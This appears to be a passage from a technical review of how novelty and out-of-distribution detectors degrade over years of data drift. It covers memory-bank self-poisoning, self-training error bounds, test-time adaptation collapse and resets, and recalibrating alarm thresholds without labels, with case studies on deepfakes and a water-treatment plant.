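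Naiknaware and Sekeh don't state whether they also refreshed DPM's average patterns, so DPM may not be a frozen baseline. MCM compares pictures only with the class names, so it has nothing to refresh. Its miss rate on COCO rose from 31.1% in the third period to 39.3% in the ninth. However, MCM's miss rate rose by exactly 8.2 points on all five novel collections, and the rate for LoCoOp, another baseline, rose by exactly 6.0 on all five. Real measurements are unlikely to be that regular, so DPM is the safer comparison.

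The results don't show how many false alarms the threshold that T-QPM fixed at the start would have raised by the tenth period, which would be the most useful number for an operator. The miss rate at 5% false alarms is computed with a new threshold in each period, and AUROC uses no threshold, so neither measure tests the fixed one.

All five novel collections contain general photographs with captions. T-QPM's AUROC is above 0.95 on every one of them, far higher than other CLIP detectors scored on the closely related classes in OOD-X, so these collections are probably fairly easy to detect. Some of their pictures may not be novel, because COCO includes buses and laptops, and CLEAR's original ten subjects include buses and computers. Naiknaware and Sekeh don't explain where the captions for the CLEAR photographs come from. If those captions differ in style from the others, T-QPM could use the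 style to tell the collections apart.

The novel collections stay the same while the normal photographs change, so the results can be roughly compared with the toy calculation in which normal scores drift towards a fixed novelty. If both sets of scores follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, their means are √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations apart. For DPM, this distance shrinks from 1.69 to 1.45, or by about 0.026 per period, a quarter of the rate in the toy calculation. If each period is a year and the trend continues, the AUROC would be about 0.75 after thirty years, or about 0.70 at the faster rate of the last three periods. Both figures are extrapolations from a single decade. The acceleration is not a sign of compounding, because neither detector learns from its own decisions.

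### Twenty-one deepfake generators

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, set out to show that a detector's calibration decays over time. The detectors in this study estimate the probability that a picture of a face is fake and don't flag novel inputs in general. They are well calibrated when the predicted probabilities match the actual share of fakes, and the calibration error is the average gap between the two.

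The main test ran Xception, an image classifier trained on face swaps, on fakes from 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. For each generator, Biswas measured the detector's AUROC for separating fakes from real pictures and its calibration error. The error tended to be larger on newer generators, with a correlation of 0.30 between release year and error. AUROC was a far better predictor of the error, with a correlation of −0.98.

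A partial correlation estimates how two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. Write t for release year, e for error and k for skill. Then

r(t, e | k) = [r(t, e) − r(t, k) · r(k, e)] / √([1 − r(t, k)²] · [1 − r(k, e)²])

The correlation between year and skill was −0.30. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore about 0.30 − (−0.30)(−0.98), which is almost zero, and Biswas reports a partial correlation of 0.01. Biswas concludes from this that time has no independent effect and that earlier signs of decay reflected falling skill.

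The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is easy to misread. The partial correlation between year and error, with skill held fixed, can be zero even when calibration gets worse every year. This happens if skill falls every year and error depends only on skill, because time then affects error only through the variable being held fixed. Similarly, a tyre's age might not predict skidding among tyres with equal tread, even though tread wears down with age.

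Biswas's figures fit this reading. In a straight-line fit through the 21 generators, AUROC falls by about 0.025 a year. If that continued, the average would drop from 0.71 in 2021 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, by about 2030. With so few generators, the trend could easily be chance, so the study leaves open whether newer generators are harder.

A correlation of −0.98 also means that skill accounts for 96% of the variation in calibration error, which leaves little for any other variable to explain. The correlation is this strong partly because both numbers come from the same scores on the same pictures. A detector that mistakes most fakes for real pictures will have both low skill and a large calibration error.

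The result for a deployed detector is less clear. Biswas fitted a correction to the probabilities using six face-swap generators, then applied it unchanged to all 21. The correlation between year and the remaining error was 0.36, whether or not skill was held fixed. That isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so a sizeable effect of time is still possible. Much of the correlation comes from rddm, an unusual generator from 2024. Without rddm, the correlation with skill held fixed falls to about 0.2.

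Individual generators give better evidence that the calendar is a poor guide.

| Generator | Year | Kind of fake | Skill (AUROC) | Error with the frozen correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faceswap | 2016 | Face swap | 0.89 | 4% |
| wav2lip | 2019 | Altered expression | 0.47 | 43% |
| facedancer | 2023 | Face swap | 0.93 | 1% |
| pixart | 2023 | Entirely synthetic | 0.43 | 51% |

The detector did slightly better on a face swap from 2023 than on one from 2016, and it failed on another kind of fake from 2019. The errors for face swaps are small partly because Biswas fitted the correction to those generators, but that correction can't explain the differences in skill.

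Labels repair calibration better than they repair skill. About 100 labelled pictures from a new generator were enough to cut calibration error to between 3% and 5%, even where skill was very low. But if a detector can't separate fakes from real pictures, its recalibrated output can only give the correct overall rate of fakes. A novelty detector that can no longer rank novel inputs above familiar ones has the same problem.

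### The direction of drift

A simple calculation shows why years are a poor measure of damage. Suppose a detector's score depends on one direction in its feature space, and ordinary inputs drift by v standard deviations a year at an angle θ to that direction. After t years, the score has moved by

t · v · cos θ

With v = 1 and the toy calculation's threshold, set for 5% false alarms, a detector flags more than half of its inputs within two years if they drift straight towards the threshold. Thirty years of drift at right angles to the score would leave the false alarm rate unchanged. In a space of 512 features, the cosine between a random drift direction and the score direction is typically about 0.044 in magnitude, so thirty years of drift move the score by about 1.3. False alarms then rise to 37% or fall to 0.15%, depending on the sign.

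The calculation fits these cases, even though real drift isn't random and a score such as the Mahalanobis distance responds to many directions at once. New camera models changed the photographs in CLEAR without removing what CLIP uses to recognize a camera. The portraits in Yearbook seem to have moved into a region where the network's cues failed, and then partly out again.

We also can't tell from the size of a change whether it helps or harms a detector. Biswas measured how far each detector's scores on a new generator had moved from its scores on a reference set. For Xception, larger shifts went with higher skill (correlation 0.96). The correlation was −0.34 for a second network, EfficientNet, and −0.94 for a CLIP model, which had a different reference set. An alarm that treated every large shift as harmful would have flagged the generators that Xception handled best.

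## Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Unlike the frozen detectors described so far, a self-updating detector learns from its own decisions, so one mistake can lead to the next and its failures can compound in the strict sense. How far they compound depends on a few quantities that researchers have begun to measure.

### Banks of past inputs

A memory-bank detector stores the features of inputs it has judged normal or novel and compares later inputs with them. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues uses a fixed bank built from training images, while newer detectors keep adding to theirs after deployment.

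Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, describe a detector with two banks (this is a fourth Yang). One holds the most recognizable crops of training images and never changes. The other collects suspected novelties while the detector runs. If sim(x, bank) is the cosine similarity between x and the k-th most similar item in a bank, the novelty score is

s(x) = sim(x, novel bank) − sim(x, normal bank)

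Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.6 to the normal bank and 0.3 to the novel one, so it scores −0.3. If the novel bank then gains some images of the same new kind, the image's similarity to that bank might rise to 0.8 and its score to 0.2. The detector would then be better at recognizing that kind of novelty, without labels or retraining. But if it had stored ordinary cats as novelties, the next cat's score would rise in the same way.

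With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and a 5% false-alarm rate, OODD missed 25% of clearly different images, such as digits and textures, while the nearest-neighbour detector missed 54%. OODD missed 57% of novel images that resemble CIFAR-100, slightly more than some simple confidence scores did.

### A model of self-poisoning

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, models how wrong items build up in a bank. Let r be the share of items in the bank that are wrong, and q(r) the chance that the next stored item is wrong. In a bank of suspected novelties, a wrong item is a normal input. If the newest items make up a share g of a growing bank, then on average

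new r = r + g [q(r) − r]

In the simplest case q is a straight line, q(r) = a + b·r. Here a is the chance of storing a wrong item when the bank is clean, and b is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much the wrong items already in the bank raise that chance. The share stops changing when q(r) equals r, which happens at

r = a/(1 − b)

with a cap at 1. If b is 1 or more and a is above zero, q(r) exceeds r all the way up, and the bank fills with wrong items. Balachandran proves that a bank that keeps growing approaches these values with probability 1.

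| Chance of a wrong item with a clean bank (a) | Final share wrong, no feedback (b = 0) | Final share wrong, b = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 100% |

Balachandran compares b to the reproduction number of an infection. In a bank of fixed size, each wrong item leads on average to b more wrong ones before a newer item replaces it. With b = 0.95, the sum 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … is 20, so feedback multiplies the original errors by 20 until it reaches the cap.

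Errors therefore compound whenever b is above zero, but they level off if b is below 1. The toy equation for the displaced threshold has the same form, with k = −g(1 − b). Feedback also slows recovery. Suppose a bank of fixed size replaces 1% of its items with every batch and has too many wrong items after a bad week. Half of the excess disappears in about 70 batches without feedback, but takes about 1,400 batches when b = 0.95.

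If q is S-shaped instead of straight, the bank can have two stable states, one fairly clean and one badly contaminated. A temporary surge of errors could then move the bank from the clean state to the contaminated one, where it would stay after the surge ended. That would be a serious problem for a detector used for decades, but Balachandran's measurements fit a straight line well, and the experiments did not test for a lasting shift.

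### Forced errors and feedback

The experiments cover 96 settings, each combining a trained network with a set of normal inputs and a set of novel ones. The inputs include photographs, text and scanned documents. Balachandran varied the contamination rate from 1% to 50% and had the novel inputs arrive at random or in bursts.

A detector with an unprotected bank of suspected novelties did worst when novelty came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream. Its AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than the same detector's without the bank, and more than 90% of the "novel" items in the bank were normal. In a replication with new random seeds, the loss was 0.114. Contamination didn't cause all of the loss, because Balachandran also found that comparing inputs with even a clean bank of novelties made the ranking worse.

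These detectors store a fixed share of every batch, so they can store the wrong inputs even without feedback. The worst case is when novel inputs are rare and clustered. Suppose a detector ranks inputs perfectly and stores the strangest tenth of each batch. If 10% of inputs are novel and they arrive evenly, everything it stores is novel. If they arrive in solid blocks instead, nine batches in ten contain nothing novel, but the detector still stores a tenth of each, so 90% of its bank is not novel. If only 1% of inputs are novel and they arrive in solid blocks, the figure is 99%.

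Balachandran estimated a straight line for each of the 96 settings and found slopes (b) between 0.93 and 0.96. A slope near 1 would appear even without feedback, so these estimates don't show that almost every error causes another. For example, if three detectors store wrong items 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, regardless of what is already in their banks, the share of wrong items in each bank will settle at the same percentage. Plotting the chance of the next error against that share gives a line with a slope of exactly 1. Each of Balachandran's 96 estimates has this problem because it combines runs with very different contamination rates. Balachandran, too, attributes the narrow range of b to the rule of storing a fixed share.

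Separate estimates for each contamination rate are more informative. The last column applies the formula a/(1 − b) to them.

| Novel inputs in the stream | a | b | Predicted final share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

At 1% novelty, forced errors account for nearly all of the collapse, and feedback adds only three percentage points. At 10%, feedback raises the share of wrong items from 17% to 74%. Compounding therefore matters most at intermediate and high rates of novelty. These estimates still pool different settings, so some of the apparent feedback may be the same artefact.

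The results may not carry over to OODD. Balachandran tested simplified detectors that store a fixed share of each batch, selecting inputs by comparing them with the bank being filled. Yang, Zhu and colleagues describe OODD as selecting inputs by their similarity to the normal bank, which never changes. Once its novel bank is full, a new input enters only if it looks stranger than the least strange item there. A long run of normal inputs would therefore add few wrong items to the novel bank, and those items would not help others enter. Drift could still fill the novel bank with ordinary inputs as they became less like the training images, but those errors would accumulate without compounding.

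Detectors that store the inputs they judge most normal also lost much less, 0.026 on average. When novel inputs are rare, the inputs that look most normal nearly always are normal.

A cleaner way to measure feedback is to put errors into a bank of stored examples on purpose and see whether they persist. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) reports a test like this on a classifier that stores examples of each known class. When every stored example started in the wrong class, the share in the right class rose steadily to 66% with one network and 73% with another, averaged over 11 datasets, so feedback was not strong enough to sustain most of the errors. The classifier sorts inputs into known classes and does not detect novelty, so the result shows only that self-poisoning is not inevitable.

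### Deciding what to store on frozen evidence

Balachandran's remedy, called WARDEN, is to stop consulting the bank about what should enter it. WARDEN keeps a separate reserve of inputs known to be normal, which never changes. For each new input, it calculates a p-value p, roughly the share of the reserve that is at least as strange. It then converts p into a measure of evidence,

e = 0.1 · p^(−0.9)

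To store k inputs from a batch of 64, the detector requires each to have an e-value of at least 640/k. No input with a p-value above about 0.6% can meet this requirement. Wrong items already in the bank don't affect either threshold, so the feedback disappears at any contamination rate. In the main experiments, the share of wrong items never exceeded 11%.

With Balachandran's reserve of 1,500 inputs, even an input stranger than everything in the reserve has an e of only about 72, so WARDEN stores nothing unless at least nine of the 64 inputs in a batch are that strange. It can therefore learn from novel inputs that arrive in a burst, but not from those that arrive one at a time.

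The protected bank also helped little. WARDEN allots half of its permitted false alarms to the bank and half to the original score. Adding the bank typically did not improve detection, and WARDEN caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer novel inputs than the original score did with the full allowance. Adding thousands of genuinely normal inputs to a normal bank changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. On these features, a frozen detector would have been the better choice, as Balachandran reports. This conflicts with the large gains in *OODD*, which used a different storage rule and different test conditions.

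WARDEN also needs its reserve to stay representative of normal inputs. The reserve in the experiments came from the same data as the normal part of the stream. In the same study, thresholds set on older training data produced nearly twice the nominal rate of false alarms. In the toy calculation, where normal scores drift upwards by 0.1 standard deviations a year, the share of normal inputs with a p-value below 0.6% would be 7% after ten years, 30% after twenty and 69% after thirty. Many of these inputs would then enter the bank as novelties. The share grows only because of drift, since wrong items in the bank still can't change the reserve. But operators would restore the feedback if they renewed the reserve with inputs the detector had judged normal.

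Evidence saved before deployment and kept fixed can also guide more useful updates. *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) adapts a detector for measurements from machines such as servers. Before deployment, it records the features of known normal examples that would raise false alarms. After deployment, it treats an alarm as false if the input closely resembles one of these examples, and learns from that input. It also learns from some unflagged inputs, selected in a similar way. These updates change only small modules added to the original detector, which stays fixed.

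On data from one server, this raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.87. An older method, which updates the whole detector on everything it judges normal, also beat the frozen detector in most comparisons, though on another server one version lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.86. These records span only weeks, so they show that self-updating can help over a short period. However, if a real fault resembled an old false alarm, the detector would learn to ignore similar faults.

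Human corrections avoid that risk. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) changes the detector's memory bank only when an operator has judged an individual case. Asking the operator about the cases the detector was least sure of worked no better than asking about random ones.

### Error bounds for gradual self-training

A bank changes only what a detector compares its inputs with, whereas self-training changes the model itself. A classifier labels the newest inputs, a new classifier learns from those labels, and the process repeats as the data drift.

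Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved the first useful limit on the resulting error. They consider a linear classifier with two classes. Its loss L lies between 0 and 1 and penalizes both wrong and hesitant answers. The data pass through distributions P₀, P₁, …, P_T, with n unlabelled examples at each step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss after T steps satisfies

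L(θ, P_T) ≤ β^(T+1) (α₀ + [4BR + √(2 log(2T/δ))]/√n), where β = 2/(1 − ρR)

Here α₀ is the loss at the start, B limits the typical size of the inputs and R limits the size of the classifier's weights. Training aims for a margin of 1/R between the examples and the decision boundary. The furthest any example moves in one step, ρ, must be smaller than that margin so that the old classifier still labels most examples correctly.

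Since β is at least 2, the bound at least doubles at every step, however small the drift. With a starting loss of 1% and unlimited data, it exceeds 1 after six steps and no longer constrains the loss. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially. After 2T steps it is at least ½ · 2^T · α₀, up to a limit of 0.5. Starting from 1%, it reaches 0.5 within 14 steps.

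Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, reduce the growth of the bound from exponential to linear (this Wang is not the one who defined semantic shift). If ε₀ is the initial error, their bound on the error after T steps is

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

where Δ is the average distance between one distribution and the next. The O hides constants, and the Õ also hides logarithms. In the older proof, each step multiplies the previous error by at least 2. In the new one, each step only adds to it.

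A linear bound doesn't exclude compounding, because an error that keeps doubling from 1% until it reaches 50% still fits under a steep enough line, and the constants hidden in the O notation can make the line that steep. The bound also doesn't show that self-training beats leaving the classifier unchanged. Wang, Li and Zhao prove that any fixed classifier's error changes between two distributions by at most a constant times the distance between them. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives a fixed classifier the bound ε₀ + O(TΔ), which is the self-training bound without its later terms.

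Those terms arise from learning on guessed labels. If a team divides a fixed number of inputs among ten times as many updates, n falls to a tenth and T/√n grows about 32-fold. In experiments on four datasets, Wang, Li and Zhao found that the final error first fell and then rose as the number of updates increased, so updating as often as possible is not the safest policy.

Kumar and colleagues also tested self-training on decades of real change, using Portraits, a dataset drawn from the same archive of school photographs as Yearbook. A classifier trained to tell girls from boys in pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other pictures from those years, but 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. One round of self-training on pictures from the later period raised this to 77%. Self-training forward in time through the unlabelled pictures in between gave 84%.

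Over more than three decades, the self-trained classifier's error grew from 2% to 16%, while the frozen one's grew to 25%. This is the best evidence that learning from one's own labels can help over such a period. The improvement depended on regularization, the limit on the classifier's weights, without which the error rose to 23%. The setting was also favourable because, as in Yearbook, no new classes appeared. Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes that class proportions stay constant, which a burst of novel inputs would violate.

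### Collapse and resets

Test-time adaptation updates a neural network on every batch of unlabelled inputs while it is in use. Tent, a popular method, adjusts some of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. This often helps at first, but it also makes the network more confident in its wrong predictions. The studies below measure classification, not novelty detection, but a confidence or distance detector built on such a network would compute its scores from the altered network.

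Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a test long enough to show what happens later. Each run of their benchmark, CCC, has 7.5 million ImageNet pictures with two kinds of corruption, one fading as the other grows. The difficulty stays constant for a network that doesn't adapt. The older test in the first column of results has a tenth as many pictures.

| Method | Accuracy, older test | Accuracy, CCC-Easy | Accuracy, CCC-Medium | Accuracy, CCC-Hard |
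|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA improves on Tent by ignoring uncertain or repetitive predictions. It looked excellent on the older test but collapsed at two of the three difficulty levels on the longer one. EATA also penalizes the network for moving away from its original weights, and it was the only earlier adaptation method that survived the longer test. But it did worse than the unadapted model when Press and colleagues used a vision transformer. Recomputing the normalization statistics for each batch never caused collapse, presumably because nothing learned from one batch carries over to the next.

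RDumb is essentially ETA, except that it returns to its original weights every 1,000 batches, about 117 times in a run. It did better than every method designed to prevent collapse. Errors can still compound, but only until the next reset.

Other methods let the network learn from a "teacher", a slowly moving average of its own past weights. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that this only postpones the problem. At the usual setting, each step gives the teacher's old weights 99.9% of the average and the network's current weights 0.1%. The original model's share falls to half after about 700 steps and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher's weights come almost entirely from the network's self-training.

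One experiment repeated a sequence of corrupted images 20 times. With a moving teacher, average accuracy was 27% for a single pass but 8% over all 20, compared with 18% without adaptation. With a fixed teacher, it was 29% and 31%. With the CoTTA method, a teacher that moved even more slowly beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100. A team that chose after 20 repetitions would have chosen the wrong teacher, so no finite test can establish that a self-updating system is stable.

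Freezing the teacher removes the feedback for the same reason as freezing WARDEN's reserve, but it cut accuracy over the 20 repetitions to 35%, compared with 53% for CoTTA's usual moving teacher. Sójka and colleagues expect the moving teacher would eventually have collapsed there too, because the adapted model misclassified a growing number of images that the original model got right.

Resetting on a fixed schedule may interrupt useful learning or come too late. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, watch for a typical symptom of collapse, in which the network assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes. When the network's predictions become more concentrated than their running average, the researchers reset only the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to start. On CCC-Hard, this raised the accuracy of a recent method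 from 12.5% to 22.2%, while resets at fixed intervals raised it to 15.4%. When the timing of the corruptions was irregular, fixed resets slightly reduced accuracy, but the triggered ones still helped.

Memory banks can provide a similar warning. The system in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) stores one confidently classified input per class and regularly reclassifies them. If the network has begun to favour a few classes, the labels of the stored inputs shift towards those classes, and the system can restore both the network and the bank to their original state. Such alarms work best for sudden failures. In the scheme of Lim and colleagues, the running average might shift along with a slow enough collapse and never trigger a reset.

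CCC also makes resets look safer than they would be over decades. Because Press and colleagues hold the difficulty constant, the original model is as good a starting point at the end of a run as at the beginning. Under steady drift, it would suit the inputs less well at each reset. On CCC-Hard, where the original model is only 1.5% accurate, RDumb reaches less than 10%. The system's owners would have to replace the restore point periodically, and if they used the adapted model without checking it against fresh labels, every later reset would bring back that model's errors.

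## Resetting the alarm threshold as the world drifts

The least invasive way to maintain a detector is to move only the threshold and leave the network and its scores alone. Because the network isn't retrained, it can't collapse as a self-trained one can. In the toy calculation where normal and novel scores drift together, moving the threshold would repair the detector completely. But it is hard to know where to put the threshold without labels for the new inputs.

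### How soon a threshold is wrong

Balachandran used the detectors' training data to set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. On new normal inputs, the false-alarm rate averaged 19.4%. The features of the new inputs had a different spread, so shifting the training data to the new average removed none of the excess false alarms. Correcting both the average and the spread with known normal inputs removed about 75% of the excess. Estimating that correction from the unlabelled stream removed only about 38%.

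These thresholds were probably wrong because the detector had been fitted to the training inputs and so scored them as too familiar. Age wasn't the cause, since both sets of inputs came from the same benchmarks. A threshold set on normal inputs from outside the training data gave the intended false-alarm rate of 10.0%.

In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, Sánchez Andreu (2026) found larger errors in detectors that use vibrations to find faults in machine bearings. An image network receives the vibrations as pictures, and each detector computes a Mahalanobis distance on the network's features. The threshold was set so that only about 0.1% of the windows (short stretches of signal) from early in a bearing's life exceeded it. The table gives the actual false-alarm rates on other normal records of the same bearings.

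| Test run | Network with apparently untrained weights | Network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Second | 0.50% | 2.1% |
| Fourth | 0.05% | 3.5% |

The first network was meant to transfer knowledge from gravitational-wave detectors, but its weights had probably never loaded, and Sánchez Andreu withdrew the earlier claims about it. The false-alarm rates still show how poorly a threshold can transfer. In the reference data, only four of 3,720 windows exceeded the threshold. If the windows were independent, the true rate would probably be between 0.03% and 0.3%, so chance can't explain most of the rates in the table. Here too, the same data was used to fit the detector and set its threshold, with 1,280 features per window. In a test on other bearings, a detector whose reference data came from outside each bearing's own record wrongly flagged an average of 69% of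 early measurements.

A team can avoid some of this by setting its threshold on enough fresh normal data, so that the detector starts with roughly the false-alarm rate the team intended.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value makes that procedure exact. The operator keeps a reserve of n normal inputs that played no part in building the detector. In the form given by *ConfHit* (2026), with the inequality turned round so that higher scores are stranger, the p-value of a new input x is

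p(x) = (1 + number of reserve inputs with s(x_i) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

This is nearly the same number as the credibility that Transcendent calculates for Android apps.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the n + 1 inputs were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new normal input is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds for any score, even one that ranks inputs at random, which gives 5% false alarms but also misses 95% of out-of-distribution inputs.

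The guarantee holds on average over all the reserves an operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the p-values of different new inputs depend on each other because they share one reserve. If the reserve happens to contain few strange inputs, every later p-value is too low. With a nominal rate of 5%, the actual rate will usually lie between about 2% and 10% for a reserve of 99, and between 3.7% and 6.4% for a reserve of 999. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for the particular reserve in hand.

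Drift breaks exchangeability. After ten years, a normal input no longer resembles a random member of the old reserve, so the p-values lose calibration just as a fixed threshold does. Operators can restore the guarantee by collecting a new reserve, but somebody then has to confirm that its inputs are normal.

### Recalibrating without labels

Balachandran proposes a correction, called CDC, that uses only the old reserve and a window of recent unlabelled inputs. If a share π of the stream is novel, normal inputs make up the other 1 − π. A threshold that flags at most α(1 − π) of the whole stream therefore can't flag more than a share α of the normal inputs, even if every alarm is false. The operator needs only an upper limit on π, not knowledge of which inputs are normal.

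CDC estimates that limit and sets the threshold as follows:

1. It computes the p-value of each recent input against the old reserve.
2. It counts how many exceed 0.5. About half the normal inputs should, while novel ones should mostly have low p-values. If 46% of all inputs exceed 0.5, the estimate of π is 1 − 0.46/0.5, or 8%.
3. It adds a margin for sampling error. With 4,000 inputs and a 95% confidence setting, the margin is 4.3 points, which raises the estimate to 12.3%.
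4. For α = 10%, it may flag 10% × (1 − 0.123), or 8.8%, of the stream. It subtracts a second margin of 2.2 points and puts the threshold where it flags the strangest 6.6%.

If normal inputs have drifted towards higher scores, fewer p-values exceed 0.5 and the estimate of π is too high. The threshold is then stricter than necessary, which errs on the side of fewer false alarms.

In 1,695 tests with noticeably stale thresholds and at most 10% novel inputs, CDC's false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a permitted 10%. In exchange, it caught fewer novel inputs, with a median of 67% as many as a threshold set on current normal data. The median was 81% when novel inputs made up 1% of the stream, 75% at 5% and 54% at 10%.

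The margins also make CDC unsuitable for strict alarm limits. If α is 1%, a margin of 2.2 points is larger than α itself, so CDC can't flag anything. The window would need more than 18,000 inputs before CDC could raise any alarm, and about 1.8 million if α were 0.1%, the rate the bearing detectors were meant to achieve.

The estimate of π becomes a larger problem over decades. If normal and novel scores rise together, as in the toy calculation, and nobody renews the reserve, CDC wrongly counts more and more of this drift as novel inputs. With a nominal rate of 5%, few actual novelties and no sampling margins, its estimate of π reaches 68% after ten years and 95% after twenty. The threshold becomes stricter each time, and the miss rate rises from 9% to 20% after ten years, 44% after twenty and 74% after thirty.

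Balachandran also describes a version that avoids the estimate. The owners choose in advance the largest share of novel inputs they will plan for, say 5%, and CDC uses that figure as π. In the same calculation, the miss rate then stays at 9% for all thirty years because the threshold follows the stream. It would also follow scores that drift downwards, which would make a fixed threshold stop raising alarms. The guarantee fails if the true share exceeds the chosen one, and the owners can't always tell from the unlabelled data that it has.

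### Two worlds with the same data

Balachandran proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, using two situations that no method can tell apart without labels. Suppose the limit on false alarms is 10% and exactly 10% of normal inputs used to exceed the old threshold.

1. In the first world, normal inputs haven't changed, but 5% of the stream is now novel. The novel inputs score exactly like the strangest tenth of the normal ones. The share of the stream above the old threshold is 95% × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%.
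2. In the second world, nothing is novel. Normal inputs have drifted, and their scores now have the same distribution as the whole stream in the first world. Again, 14.5% exceed the old threshold.
3. A rule that uses no labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it chooses the same threshold in both.
4. In the second world every alarm is false. To respect the limit, the rule may flag only 10% of the stream, which is 69% of the inputs above the old threshold.
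5. In the first world, novel inputs are mixed evenly among the inputs above the old threshold, so the same rule catches 69% of them.

For any α and π, a rule that keeps false alarms at α in the second world can catch at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the novel inputs in the first.

| Novel share of the stream (π) | Most it can catch, α = 10% | Most it can catch, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
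| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 20% | 36% | 5% |

The detector in this example is a good one. Its AUROC in the first world is 0.95, because a novel input always outscores nine tenths of normal inputs and, on average, half of the rest. With the old threshold, it would catch every novel input and raise false alarms on exactly 10% of normal inputs. The loss comes entirely from not knowing whether the old threshold is still right.

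If the share of novel inputs grew slowly from 1% to 20%, the rule would still flag a tenth of the stream, but the most it could catch would fall from 92% to 36% of the novel inputs. An operator who tracked only the number of alarms could not detect this change.

The limit applies to the worst case, in which novel inputs look exactly like unusual normal ones. Balachandran says the benchmark inputs were easier than that, which is how CDC kept 75% of detections at π = 5%, where the worst-case limit is 69%. But the worst case is plausible when somebody is trying to evade detection. In a test of WARDEN, the protected memory bank, moving the features of every novel input a quarter of the way towards the nearest normal example cut the share caught from 62% to 22%, and moving them halfway cut it to 4%.

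A few labels are enough to tell the two worlds apart. In the first, about a third of the inputs above the old threshold are novel (5 out of 14.5), and in the second none are. If an expert examined ten randomly chosen inputs above the threshold in the first world, the chance of finding no novel ones would be about 1.5%. With 1% novelty, 50 labels would be enough. This assumes that the expert can recognize a novel input by looking at it.

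### What normal data can teach

Detectors face other limits even before drift begins. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a detector can be learned from normal examples alone. They call detection learnable over a set of situations if, given enough examples, a single algorithm approaches the best result possible for its type of model in every situation.

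Out-of-distribution detection isn't learnable over all situations, because novel inputs may overlap with normal ones. Suppose half of all normal inputs fall in some region. Most novel inputs might fall there too, or none might. The right decision for that region can differ between these two situations, but the normal examples are the same in both, so more of them won't help.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even when normal and novel inputs never overlap, detection with one common type of network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but so many are possible that we can conclude little from this about any real training set. The more useful results are for restricted cases, such as novel images that differ clearly from the normal ones in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector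 to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find that several of the negative results about learnability become positive if the number of examples needed may vary from one situation to another. That is a reasonable way to define learning in a stable world, but under drift the situation may change before enough examples arrive.

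The two kinds of limit have different remedies. In the two-worlds argument, the detector ranks inputs well, and a few labels are enough to set the threshold. If the detector never learned to separate novel inputs from normal ones, changing the threshold will not help.

### A water-treatment plant from 2015 to 2019

In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tested threshold resets on records from several years at SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. Their neural network learns to reconstruct normal readings, and its reconstruction error is the novelty score. One version uses 51 sensors and actuators, and another uses the plant's network traffic, including the contents of some messages.

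They set the threshold on jumps in the score from one ten-second window to the next, aiming for 0.1% false alarms, or about one every three hours. On the 2015 data, the sensor version detected 20 of 41 staged attacks and the traffic version detected 22.

By 2017, the false-alarm rate of the 2015 sensor model had risen tenfold to about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour. The same few sensors kept causing them. This was real ageing in a plant where nobody was trying to evade the detector.

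Koistinen and colleagues then tried two separate repairs. They reset the 2015 model's threshold with normal data from 2017, and they trained a new model on the 2017 data. Both kept false alarms low in 2019, but the repaired sensor models no longer detected attacks effectively, and the repaired traffic models caught only two of six attacks.

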